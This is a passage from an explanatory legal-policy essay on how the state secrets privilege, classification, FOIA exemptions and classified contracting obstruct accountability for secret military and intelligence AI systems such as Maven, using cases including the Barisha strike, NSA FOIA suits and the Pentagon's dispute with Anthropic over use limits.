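# The state secrets privilege and accountability for AI built for government

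## What it takes to hold a secret AI system to account

The state secrets privilege is the United States government's right to withhold evidence from a civil lawsuit when disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court defined its modern form in United States v. Reynolds (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when an Air Force bomber crashed during a test flight. If a judge accepts the government's claim, the judge excludes the evidence and can dismiss the case if it cannot proceed without it. For decades the privilege mattered mostly to people suing over weapons accidents, spying contracts, surveillance and detention. It now also affects lawsuits over artificial intelligence, because defense and intelligence agencies run AI systems whose design and use they keep secret, and some of those systems help decide whom to watch, stop or kill.

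### The systems

The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. In the same interface, the user can check the label, compare nearby strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. A senior official told a conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

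Other systems score people using their communications data. Bulos, in *Inside Israel’s AI targeting system*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times report, describes how the Israeli military combines phone metadata, location, SIM-card changes, camera footage and social media, then compares a person's pattern of life with that of known threats. An Israeli strike that February killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old Hezbollah liaison in a Lebanese village. It is unclear what moved him from surveillance to the kill list. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that an earlier Israeli tool, Lavender, rated people in Gaza for suspected ties to armed groups. The Israeli military denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and, in a statement that Fortune (2024) carried, called Lavender a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources." Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without the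 tool's records. The American National Security Agency had its own behavioral profiling program, SKYNET, to identify Al Qaeda couriers.

Watchlisting means keeping a list of people to stop, question or follow, and checking people against it. AI can do the checking by matching faces. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, recounts New York Times reporting that an Israeli intelligence unit used tools such as Google Photos to identify Palestinians at military checkpoints. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points to face-recognition and social-media monitoring programs at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

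The government is also putting general-purpose language models on classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a 2026 release from the War Department (the Defense Department's current name), announces deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. Their models will run at Impact Level 6, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as covering information up to the secret level, and at the higher Impact Level 7. Inside Maven, language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action.

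### Evidence, reasons, consequences

Holding an AI system to account means holding to account the officials who ordered and used it and the companies that built it. This requires a body that can get evidence from them, demand reasons and impose consequences. A court can in principle do all three. An inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress, can collect documents and question staff but mostly has to leave the consequences to others. Congress can subpoena witnesses and cut off funding. A newspaper can publish what it learns but has no power to compel anyone.

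Accountability starts with evidence, and a strike in Syria shows how hard that evidence can be to get. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, American forces hit a vehicle near the village of Barisha. The attack killed two farm laborers and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven's AI had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The number of other strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in those years is still classified.

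Investigators who wanted to say what went wrong at Barisha, and whose fault it was, would need at least these:

- The specification, meaning what the Pentagon asked for. A detector of vehicles and a detector of hostile vehicles are different products. If Maven's job was only to find vehicles, the decision that this one was hostile belonged to a person.
- The training data, and whether it included anything like a Syrian hill road at night.
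- The test results, broken down by conditions. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. A single average would hide that gap.
- The alert threshold, the score above which the software draws its box or flags a name.
- The model version that was running that night.
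- The logs of what data came in, what appeared on screen, and when.
- The operators' actions and orders: who saw the alert, what they checked, who gave the command and under which rules.

The threshold can matter more than the quality of the model. Suppose a program scores a million phone users, of whom 1,000 belong to an armed group. At one setting, it catches 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, giving 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. A stricter setting might catch half the members and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the rest. That gives 500 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the people flagged still don't belong to the group. These numbers are invented, and an inquiry would seek the real ones. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist whom Bulos interviewed, asks where the militaries "put the threshold, that divides combatants and civilians,"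 and nobody outside can say.

Secret AI systems are hard to investigate partly because model versions disappear. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions when the Iran war began, although the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over contract limits on the model's use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all of the Maven work had moved to other vendors by September 2026. On February 28, the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. To learn whether Maven had any part in choosing that target, an investigator would have to recover the software as it stood that day.

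The same problems arise in litigation over AI systems that aren't secret. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines ordinary civilian litigation and finds plaintiffs and defendants in a "Catch-22": a party cannot justify a request for access without details of the system, and cannot get the details without justifying the request. The paper lists seven things that the two sides hold unequally: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Courts refused to compel disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over it. An audit of the code of a similar program, FST, found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. So a plaintiff against a defense contractor is already at a disadvantage before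 anyone mentions national security.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that the executive branch has marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Officials label it confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage they expect disclosure to do. To see it, a person needs a clearance, which an agency grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the information agrees that the person requires it for official work. A lawyer who kept a top-secret clearance from an earlier government job therefore has no right to see the strike report in a client's case on the basis of that clearance alone. Federal judges and members of Congress get access because of the office they hold, without a background investigation, but their staff need clearances.

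Officials make many mistakes when they classify information, by the Pentagon's own account. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a notice to industry in which the Pentagon attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to the outdated tools used by the hundreds of officials with authority to classify information. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an Air Force AI system to take over part of the work. If the trial succeeds, that system will become the reference for all of the department's original classification decisions, presumably including those about its other AI systems.

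Caution can be justified even for documents that look harmless. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher, told DefenseScoop that an adversary can piece together sensitive information from separate declassified fragments. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Still, given the error rates, a "secret" stamp on a test report is fairly weak evidence that releasing it would hurt anyone.

### Privilege, classification, exemption and immunity

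At least four different rules can block efforts to hold a secret system to account, and getting past one does not remove the others. People who are blocked tend to blame the state secrets privilege, or just "classification," for every obstacle.

| Rule | What it does | Who decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege | Keeps evidence out of a civil lawsuit | A judge, after the government claims it | Inquiries outside court |
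| Classification | Limits who may hold information | Executive officials | Use by anyone with access, including some courts |
| National-security exemption | Takes defense or intelligence uses outside a law or regulation, so that its duties never apply | Whoever writes the law or regulation | Duties under other laws |
| Immunity | Protects a defendant from suit or liability, whether or not any secret is involved | Congress and the courts | Discipline, audits, hearings |

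Classification already keeps the strike file from Barakat. The state secrets privilege would come up only if he sued the United States over Barisha and the government formally claimed it. A judge would then have to rule on the claim. His case would probably end before that point, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the statute by which the United States consents to suits over its employees' negligence, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The government would therefore be immune even if the Pentagon published every log.

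Exemptions can keep an AI system secret before the government has any need to invoke the state secrets privilege. Federal rules require agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use, but, as Patel notes, the rules don't cover national security systems, so an agency can leave a targeting system off its list without breaking a rule or having to defend the secrecy. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to compile yearly inventories of high-impact national security AI as well, but made no provision for publishing them. According to the Brennan Center, it also let agencies waive its safeguards where these would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

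Classification alone does not prevent a judge from reading a document. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, routinely handles classified applications. Congress has required the executive branch to review that court's significant opinions for declassification, and the public has learned from released opinions how certain surveillance programs operate.

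The state secrets privilege is a rule of evidence for litigation, so it does not block an inspector general's request for Maven's test results or a congressional committee's request for its logs. But the secretary of defense can by law stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on national-security grounds. A committee may face a claim of executive privilege, a separate doctrine that protects the president's deliberations, or an agency that agrees to brief only a few members. It also has to know what to ask for. Legislators may not learn that an AI tool produced a key intelligence report, or what makes an AI-powered weapon fail, and Patel thinks many of them have little interest in finding out while both parties see AI as the key to competition with China. Some of the evidence may not exist, because the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons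 testing.

### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks 2025), by the University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks, gave the usual name to the problem of officials making secret decisions with AI systems that are hard to explain. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, where courts and legislators depend on the executive for information and tend to defer to it. The inner box is the AI, whose workings and accuracy are hard to interpret even with full access. Government lawyers with every clearance may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially one that a contractor trained. The Army had a similar problem with a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the weapons company Anduril. It warned in 2025 that the system was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorized users were reaching the data. The Army has apparently fixed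 that since.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that at a 2025 panel on the book, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the highly secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. He seems right about the secrecy, since outsiders could not examine the older techniques either. But his comparison depends on the AI being generally accurate, and someone has to be able to check that.

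Checking a secret system may not require a full explanation of the model. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so an examiner without access to the model's internals may learn about as much by querying it, given enough computing power and the user logs. For Barisha, an examiner would run the 2019 version of Maven's detector on that night's video and compare the result with what the operators did. This is possible only if the Pentagon kept the model and the footage.

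## Finding out that a system exists and what it did

The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha strike from a journalist's book, more than six years later. Another way to find out is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 statute that lets any person request records from a federal agency. The requester doesn't need a lawyer, and doesn't have to show an injury, give a reason or be American, so Barakat could file a request himself. The agency must search for the records and release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses or stalls, the requester can sue.

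### What to ask for

FOIA covers only records that already exist. An agency does not have to answer questions, so it could refuse a request to explain how Maven picks out vehicles. A request for the test reports on the detector in use in October 2019 at least gives staff specific records to look for.

In *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, a request published on MuckRock, Lassiter asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for all records related to its use of AI for "algorithms and searching", including training data and procurement contracts. In March 2023 the NSA refused to say whether it had any. It rejected Lassiter's appeal, and letters to the federal Freedom of Information Act ombudsman, who can mediate but cannot order a release, don't seem to have changed the answer.

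A year later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for documents that officials had already mentioned in public. It sent *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (Rather, 2024) to the NSA, the Pentagon's inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on March 7, 2024. The first item was an evaluation of the NSA's use of AI that the Pentagon and NSA inspectors general had finished in October 2022. The ACLU also asked for a "roadmap" and a 60-day study that the NSA's director had described to reporters in September 2023, so the agency could hardly claim that the study's existence was secret. The remaining items were another roadmap, ordered by Congress, that had to identify the AI systems the agency was already using, and any assessment since January 2022 of the risks to privacy and civil rights.

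The public inventories leave out intelligence agencies' AI, so requesters look for leads in speeches, statutes that order reports, and the unclassified summaries that inspectors general send to Congress. For example, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) mentions a joint AI evaluation.

A request can also fail because it went to the wrong office. In *Azure OpenAI Service usage at the Department of Defense*, Wiggers asked the Defense Information Systems Agency about the Pentagon's use of OpenAI models through Microsoft. After a long delay, which it blamed on its request-tracking system, the agency pointed out that the Pentagon's AI office was a separate organization. The ACLU avoided this problem by sending identical requests to every agency likely to hold a copy.

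### The exemptions an agency will cite

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The agency has to explain, in a sworn declaration, what harm disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A judge may decide the question afresh, but in practice courts accept a declaration that is reasonably detailed and plausible unless something in the record contradicts it. The 2009 executive order that the NSA cited to Lassiter forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but requesters can rarely prove that this was the motive.

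Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and it can be the harder exemption for requesters to overcome when the records belong to an intelligence agency. The National Security Act protects intelligence sources and methods. Under a 1959 statute, no law requires the NSA to disclose its organization, functions or activities. The agency has to prove only that the record falls within the statute, not that release would do damage, so a mistakenly classified record can still stay secret. The Pentagon can use another statute to withhold unclassified technical data with a military application if exporting the data would require a license. That statute could cover much of a targeting model's documentation.

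Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including lawyers' advice to an agency and staff recommendations that precede a decision. It would usually cover a memo arguing for or against buying an AI tool, but it would not cover the policy that officials finally adopt. In an earlier case, also called *ACLU v. NSA*, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2019 on records about surveillance. According to the case summary *ACLU v. NSA* (Choi, Weeks and Hibbard, 2017, since updated), the court let the government use Exemption 5 to withhold legal opinions that were not binding law, and Exemptions 1 and 3 to withhold records from the intelligence programs.

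Part of Exemption 7 protects law-enforcement techniques when disclosure could help people evade the law. It matters less for the military's face-recognition and social-media tools than for those of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which would withhold details such as the score at which a face-recognition program reports a match.

Agencies usually cite several exemptions at once, and the requester has to defeat all of them to get a given passage. The agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so documents often arrive partly blacked out. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes a redacted inspector general's report. The released text showed that NSA staff had searched intelligence data with terms that the agency's general counsel had not approved, but the number of improper searches was withheld.

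### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Lassiter received a Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that the requested records exist. The name comes from the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed this kind of answer but required the agency to explain publicly, as fully as it could, why even a yes or no would do harm.

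A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has officially acknowledged what it refuses to confirm. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had spoken about the strikes publicly. The CIA then withheld the records as classified, and in 2016 the court upheld the withholding. Defeating a Glomar response therefore makes the agency admit that records exist, but it can still argue that they are exempt from disclosure.

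The acknowledgment must come from the government and match the request. A leak doesn't count, and Katrina Manson's book would probably not count for Barisha unless an official with authority to speak for the military had confirmed the story. A general statement that the NSA uses AI does not acknowledge any particular tool. But Lassiter had asked about the NSA's use of AI in general, and by 2023 NSA officials had been discussing that in interviews for years. A court might well have found the refusal too broad. The published correspondence contains no sign that Lassiter sued.

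### Deadlines and lawsuits

An agency ordinarily has 20 working days to respond to a Freedom of Information Act request, plus ten more in "unusual circumstances." After that, the requester can sue. Defense and intelligence agencies miss the deadline on many requests, so a requester who sues often gets only a timetable for the agency's response at first.

The ACLU filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) in federal court in Manhattan on April 25, 2024, seven weeks after requesting records. By then, the NSA had refused to speed up the request and had denied an appeal of that decision. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had also refused, and the ACLU's appeal was pending. The Pentagon's inspector general had put the request in its fast queue but warned that it might miss the deadline. None of the three had released any records or explained its grounds for withholding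 them. The complaint asks for a thorough search and immediate release. It also mentions that the inspectors general had found "basic gaps in how the agency tracks its AI capabilities," which could make it harder to reconstruct what an NSA tool did.

At least part of what the ACLU sought is now public. The web page for the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still labels the report classified, but it now also links to a copy in the office's FOIA reading room, where agencies post released records. The page gives no date or reason for the posting, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted it. The ACLU (2024) listed the case as ongoing in its last update, in May 2024, and there seems to be no reported ruling on whether the NSA may withhold the roadmaps and studies.

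The other AI case is much newer. The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, asked the Defense Department on July 31, 2026 for records of how senior officials use generative AI. It sued on September 15, one working day after the extended deadline. According to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026), the suit seeks records created by the defense secretary, the deputy secretary, under secretaries, assistant secretaries, the head of the Pentagon's AI office and key advisers. The newsroom wants to know whether these officials have typed classified or otherwise sensitive information into commercial systems. The department had produced no records by the day of filing, and the case is presumably still at the stage of record searches and production schedules.

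The War Horse has some advantages over the ACLU. It has named the officials whose files the department must search, and one senior official has publicly described using these tools daily, so a Glomar response would be hard to defend. Its problems are likely to be practical. The department may not have kept the prompts, or may argue that logs on a vendor's servers are outside its control. It can also withhold classified prompts, and perhaps those an official wrote while working toward a decision.

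Once a case is under way, the agency has to justify what it withholds. It usually does so with sworn declarations and a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), which lists each withheld document, or category of documents, with a description and the exemption claimed. *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (Watzel, 2026) is typical in form. In it, a career Justice Department lawyer who supervises FOIA responses states what the office withheld and why, based on personal knowledge and staff reports. If the descriptions are too vague for a judge to test the claim, the judge can demand better ones or read the documents privately, which is called in camera review.

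Congress gave judges the power to examine classified records in Freedom of Information Act cases in 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that they could not review whether records were properly classified. Judges still use this power sparingly, and most decide national-security cases on the agency's declarations alone.

### When a judge insists on reading the document

A case about a legal memo, not AI, suggests what persuades a judge to look at a withheld document. In September 2025 the American military began bombing boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and later the eastern Pacific. A year later, the attacks had killed about 234 people. Three days after the first strikes, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the executive branch, finished a memo on their legality. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional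 Rights requested the memo in October 2025 and sued for it in December.

The department withheld the entire OLC memo under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. According to Kalmbacher (2026), in *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo*, the two sides then moved toward agreement on Exemptions 1 and 3, which could have led to a redacted release. Exemption 5 might still justify withholding the whole memo, and Judge Paul Engelmayer's 66-page ruling of September 30, 2026 focused on it.

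The plaintiffs argued that the memo was "working law," a doctrine that bars an agency from treating a document as binding policy while withholding it as mere advice. They collected public statements in which officials relied on the memo, and an ACLU letter to the judge (2026) added the acting attorney general's Senate testimony from the day before. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) answered that legal advice was only one of many inputs into the decision to strike. Engelmayer sided with the plaintiffs. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes the finding that the Defense Department had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes." As a result, the attorney-client privilege and the protection for internal deliberation no longer applied.

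A third privilege, for communications that advise the president, did not. Clayton and Aronoff (2026), in *Reply Memorandum of Law*, had argued for the government that it covered the memo whatever officials had said in testimony. A month after the ruling, Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, explained that the memo had this protection when it was written, but could lose it if the government circulated it beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than advising the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified that people in the military had seen it. The Pentagon's general counsel swore that only a limited number of senior officials or their lawyers, all with clearances and a need to know, had read the department's copy. The judge could not tell from the sworn statement who they were, or whether they had needed the memo to advise the president or to run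 the operation.

Engelmayer ordered the government to give him the memo to read privately, along with a sworn list of everyone who had had access to it, when and for what purpose. He did not order its publication, though some reports of the ruling gave that impression. The government submitted the memo but asked to be excused from providing the list, arguing that even showing it to the judge would violate the separation of powers. On October 27 Engelmayer called the government's arguments baseless. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists a second Watzel declaration on November 10 and a government letter on November 18, but no decision yet on release.

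A declaration that was too vague on the one fact that would decide the dispute seems to have prompted the order. Someone requesting AI records can look for the same weakness. The working-law argument might apply to a Pentagon directive on when operators may rely on Maven's detections, or on what score makes the software flag a person, because officials apply the directive as a rule. It would not apply to test results or logs, which are facts rather than law. It also does not overcome Exemptions 1 and 3, so a classified directive could still be released mostly redacted.

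### How much of this secrecy is justified

At a June 2026 hearing on the boat-strike memo, covered by Common Dreams, the government argued that disclosure would harm intelligence operations and sources. For AI systems, the strongest version of this worry is that disclosure could reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. An armed group that learned the score at which a program flags a phone user could try to keep its members' scores below that threshold. An army that learned that a detector misses most tanks in snow could move its tanks in snow. Changing the model may not solve this, since the next version may use the same sensors and share some of the same blind spots.

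However, there is good evidence that agencies classify too much, including the Pentagon's own admission of high error rates. In *The Classifieds*, a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter, Lauren Harper describes a declassified document, obtained through FOIA, that contradicted the Trump administration's claim that intelligence assessments supported its reasons for deporting Venezuelans to El Salvador. Examples like this can't show how often agencies overclassify, because they come from documents that the government eventually agreed to release, but they do show that secrecy sometimes protects officials from being contradicted.

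The case for withholding is much stronger for some AI records than for others. A current threshold or a breakdown of failures by weather could directly help an adversary. An adversary would probably gain little from learning that the NSA keeps poor track of its AI tools, or which rules an operator must follow before acting on an alert. Under Exemption 1, agencies are supposed to separate the two kinds of information passage by passage, but Exemption 3 often lets them withhold records without showing that disclosure would cause harm.

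### Why a refusal is not a claim of the state secrets privilege

Denying a FOIA request is legally different from claiming the state secrets privilege, although people sometimes describe a denial as the government "invoking state secrets." A FOIA officer can refuse a request by citing an exemption that Congress wrote, but only the head of a department can claim the privilege. The government rarely needs the privilege in a FOIA suit because Exemption 1 already lets it withhold classified records.

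A requester who loses a FOIA case goes without the document, but a plaintiff who loses a dispute over the privilege may lose the whole claim for an injury. Because a release under FOIA is in effect a release to the world, courts do not consider the requester's personal need for a record. In an injury suit, a judge can weigh that need and can often limit who sees the evidence, for example to the lawyers. For this reason, a FOIA exemption does not by itself keep a document out of another lawsuit. If the military refused Barakat's request for its second review of the Barisha strike, the refusal would not settle whether a judge could order the military to produce the review as evidence.

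## Classified procurement and what a contract can still require

An inquiry into the Barisha strike would need a specification, test results and logs. When a company builds the software, those records usually exist because a contract required someone to make and keep them. The contract also helps determine who may see them. Officials usually restrict information about an AI purchase in stages, and at each stage different people lose access to some of it.

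### How a purchase becomes secret

Suppose the Pentagon wants software that finds missile launchers in drone video. If the company building it will need classified information, the contracting office attaches a security classification specification (DD Form 254) to the contract. The form states what clearance the company needs, what kinds of classified material it may receive, where it may store that material and which guide its staff must follow when marking what they produce. It also forbids the company to publish anything about the contract, even unclassified facts, without the government's approval. Uncleared engineers at the company may therefore never learn how well their detector works in the field, and outside researchers can't learn it from the company. The existence and price of the contract usually stay public. The form itself is often unclassified, so it is worth requesting by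 name under FOIA.

The Pentagon may also want to hide that it is looking for such software. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let every capable company compete. One exception lets an agency approach a limited number of companies when revealing its needs would compromise national security, though it must justify this in writing and invite as many as it practicably can. A separate exception lets it skip the public notice that normally comes before a purchase if the notice would reveal the need. Without the notice, companies with a better or cheaper product may never hear of the purchase, and reporters lose what is often the first public trace of a new system.

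An April 2025 executive order directed officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies adopted the shorter text through temporary deviations, and the Pentagon's took effect in February 2026. Both national-security exceptions remain in the shorter text because they come from statutes. Under the old regulation, classified work alone did not justify skipping the notice. The statute supports the same reading, since its test is whether the notice would reveal the need.

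Many AI purchases now avoid most of that rulebook. Under an other transaction agreement, which Congress allows for research and prototypes, the Pentagon and the company negotiate most of the terms from scratch. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make these agreements a default way of buying software, and that June the Pentagon announced one with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition, provided it held one at the start. Rival companies have much weaker rights to object than they do with an ordinary contract. Auditors may also lose access, because the standard clauses on records and inspection apply only if the negotiators write them in. Congress does generally require prototype agreements above $5 million to give its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), access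 to the records. But it also lets the Pentagon withhold proposals and technical information that companies submit in confidence for these deals from FOIA requesters for five years.

A special access program restricts information more tightly than an ordinary secret or top-secret label, and officials keep a list of the people admitted. If the program is "unacknowledged", its existence is secret. The Pentagon can also exempt the program's contracts from inspection by the agency that normally checks security at contractors' sites. These restrictions shut out most of the Pentagon, including testers and lawyers who might have spotted a problem. The congressional defense committees receive reports on these programs, but for the most sensitive ones the secretary of defense may inform only each committee's chair and senior minority member.

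Subcontracts can hide who built a system. Google worked on Maven's early image recognition as a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a much less familiar company, and many Google employees learned of the work only in 2018. The main contractor passes security requirements down to its subcontractors, but the Pentagon can generally enforce its contract only against the main contractor. Unless the subcontract includes a right to inspect the training data, the Pentagon may not have one. The subcontractor, in turn, may not know what the Pentagon does with its product.

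### Who can challenge the purchase

Companies can challenge the award of a contract by filing a bid protest with the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, but taxpayers, reporters and people injured by the software cannot. Both bodies can hear protests that involve classified records, which cleared lawyers read under a protective order. A protest forces the agency to produce its file on the purchase, so a rival company can sometimes learn more about it than the public can.

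The courts have kept this route narrow, however, and the leading recent case concerns an intelligence agency's AI. In 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, hired the contractor CACI under a program called SAFFIRE. The work included computer vision, which is software that recognizes objects in images. Percipient.ai sold a computer-vision product called Mirage but had not bid on SAFFIRE because it could not supply everything the agency wanted. A 1994 statute tells agencies and their main contractors to use commercial products where practicable. Percipient sued in 2023, arguing that the agency had let CACI develop its own software without properly considering Mirage.

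Whether Percipient.ai could sue depended on the meaning of "interested party" in the Tucker Act, which gives the Court of Federal Claims power over protests. The act covers objections to a solicitation, an award, or any alleged violation of law "in connection with a procurement". The trial court dismissed the suit, but a divided panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, revived it in 2024. The panel reasoned that a company complaining only of a violation did not have to be a bidder on the main contract.

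On August 28, 2025, the full Federal Circuit reversed course and held, by seven votes to four, that Percipient.ai lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim (Bloomberg Law, *Percipient.ai's Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir*, 2025). The majority required every protester to be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. The dissenters would have kept the broader reading for suppliers who object to a violation of law rather than to an award.

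The dissenters' worry seems justified in practice. CACI had no reason to complain that the agency had preferred CACI's software, and companies that had lost the original competition had little reason to care about Mirage. After *Percipient.ai*, hardly anyone can go to court to enforce the preference for commercial products once the main contract is in place. This rule does not depend on classification or the state secrets privilege, and would be the same for a purchase of accounting software.

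### Clauses that leave evidence behind

The more promising time to protect accountability is before anyone signs. Classification limits who can read a contract, but it does not weaken the duties in it, and officials can put sensitive terms in a classified annex. For a detector like Maven's, the useful clauses would include these:

- A limit on use. The contract might let the software flag vehicles for a person to check but forbid anyone to fire on its detections alone.
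- Log retention. The company or the agency would keep each model version, with its settings and logs, for a fixed number of years.
- Test reports. The company would hand over its detailed results, with rights that let the agency show them to investigators.
- Audit rights. The standard audit clause mostly concerns costs. The agency needs a separate right to examine the model and the training data and to run its own tests, and the main contractor has to impose the same duty on its subcontractors.
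- Notice of incidents. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident and makes them preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. A detector that takes a farm truck for a military vehicle has not suffered a cyber incident, so the contract would need its own definition.

Barakat could not normally enforce any of these clauses, because he is not a party to the contract. They would help him indirectly, by ensuring that an inspector general or a judge has something to ask for. They could also hurt him, since a detailed specification that the government approved may help the contractor defend itself against an injury claim. Even the parties can't always get a court to enforce a secret contract, as the government and its contractors found when they litigated over the canceled A-12 stealth aircraft.

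Most of these clauses give the agency control over its supplier, but a limit on use can also give the supplier some control over the agency. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic has tested how much control a supplier can have.

### The terms that Anthropic would not drop

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

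Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block anything. So the company would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. The bans were therefore a fairly weak safeguard, because a use limit without logs, reports or audits depends on the user's honesty.

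The Pentagon still found the limit unacceptable. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording added to all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception.

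On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to force it to provide Claude without the bans. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal determinations followed on March 3.

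### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Section 3252, a defense procurement law from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 act directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief there that the two designations rested on separate authority.

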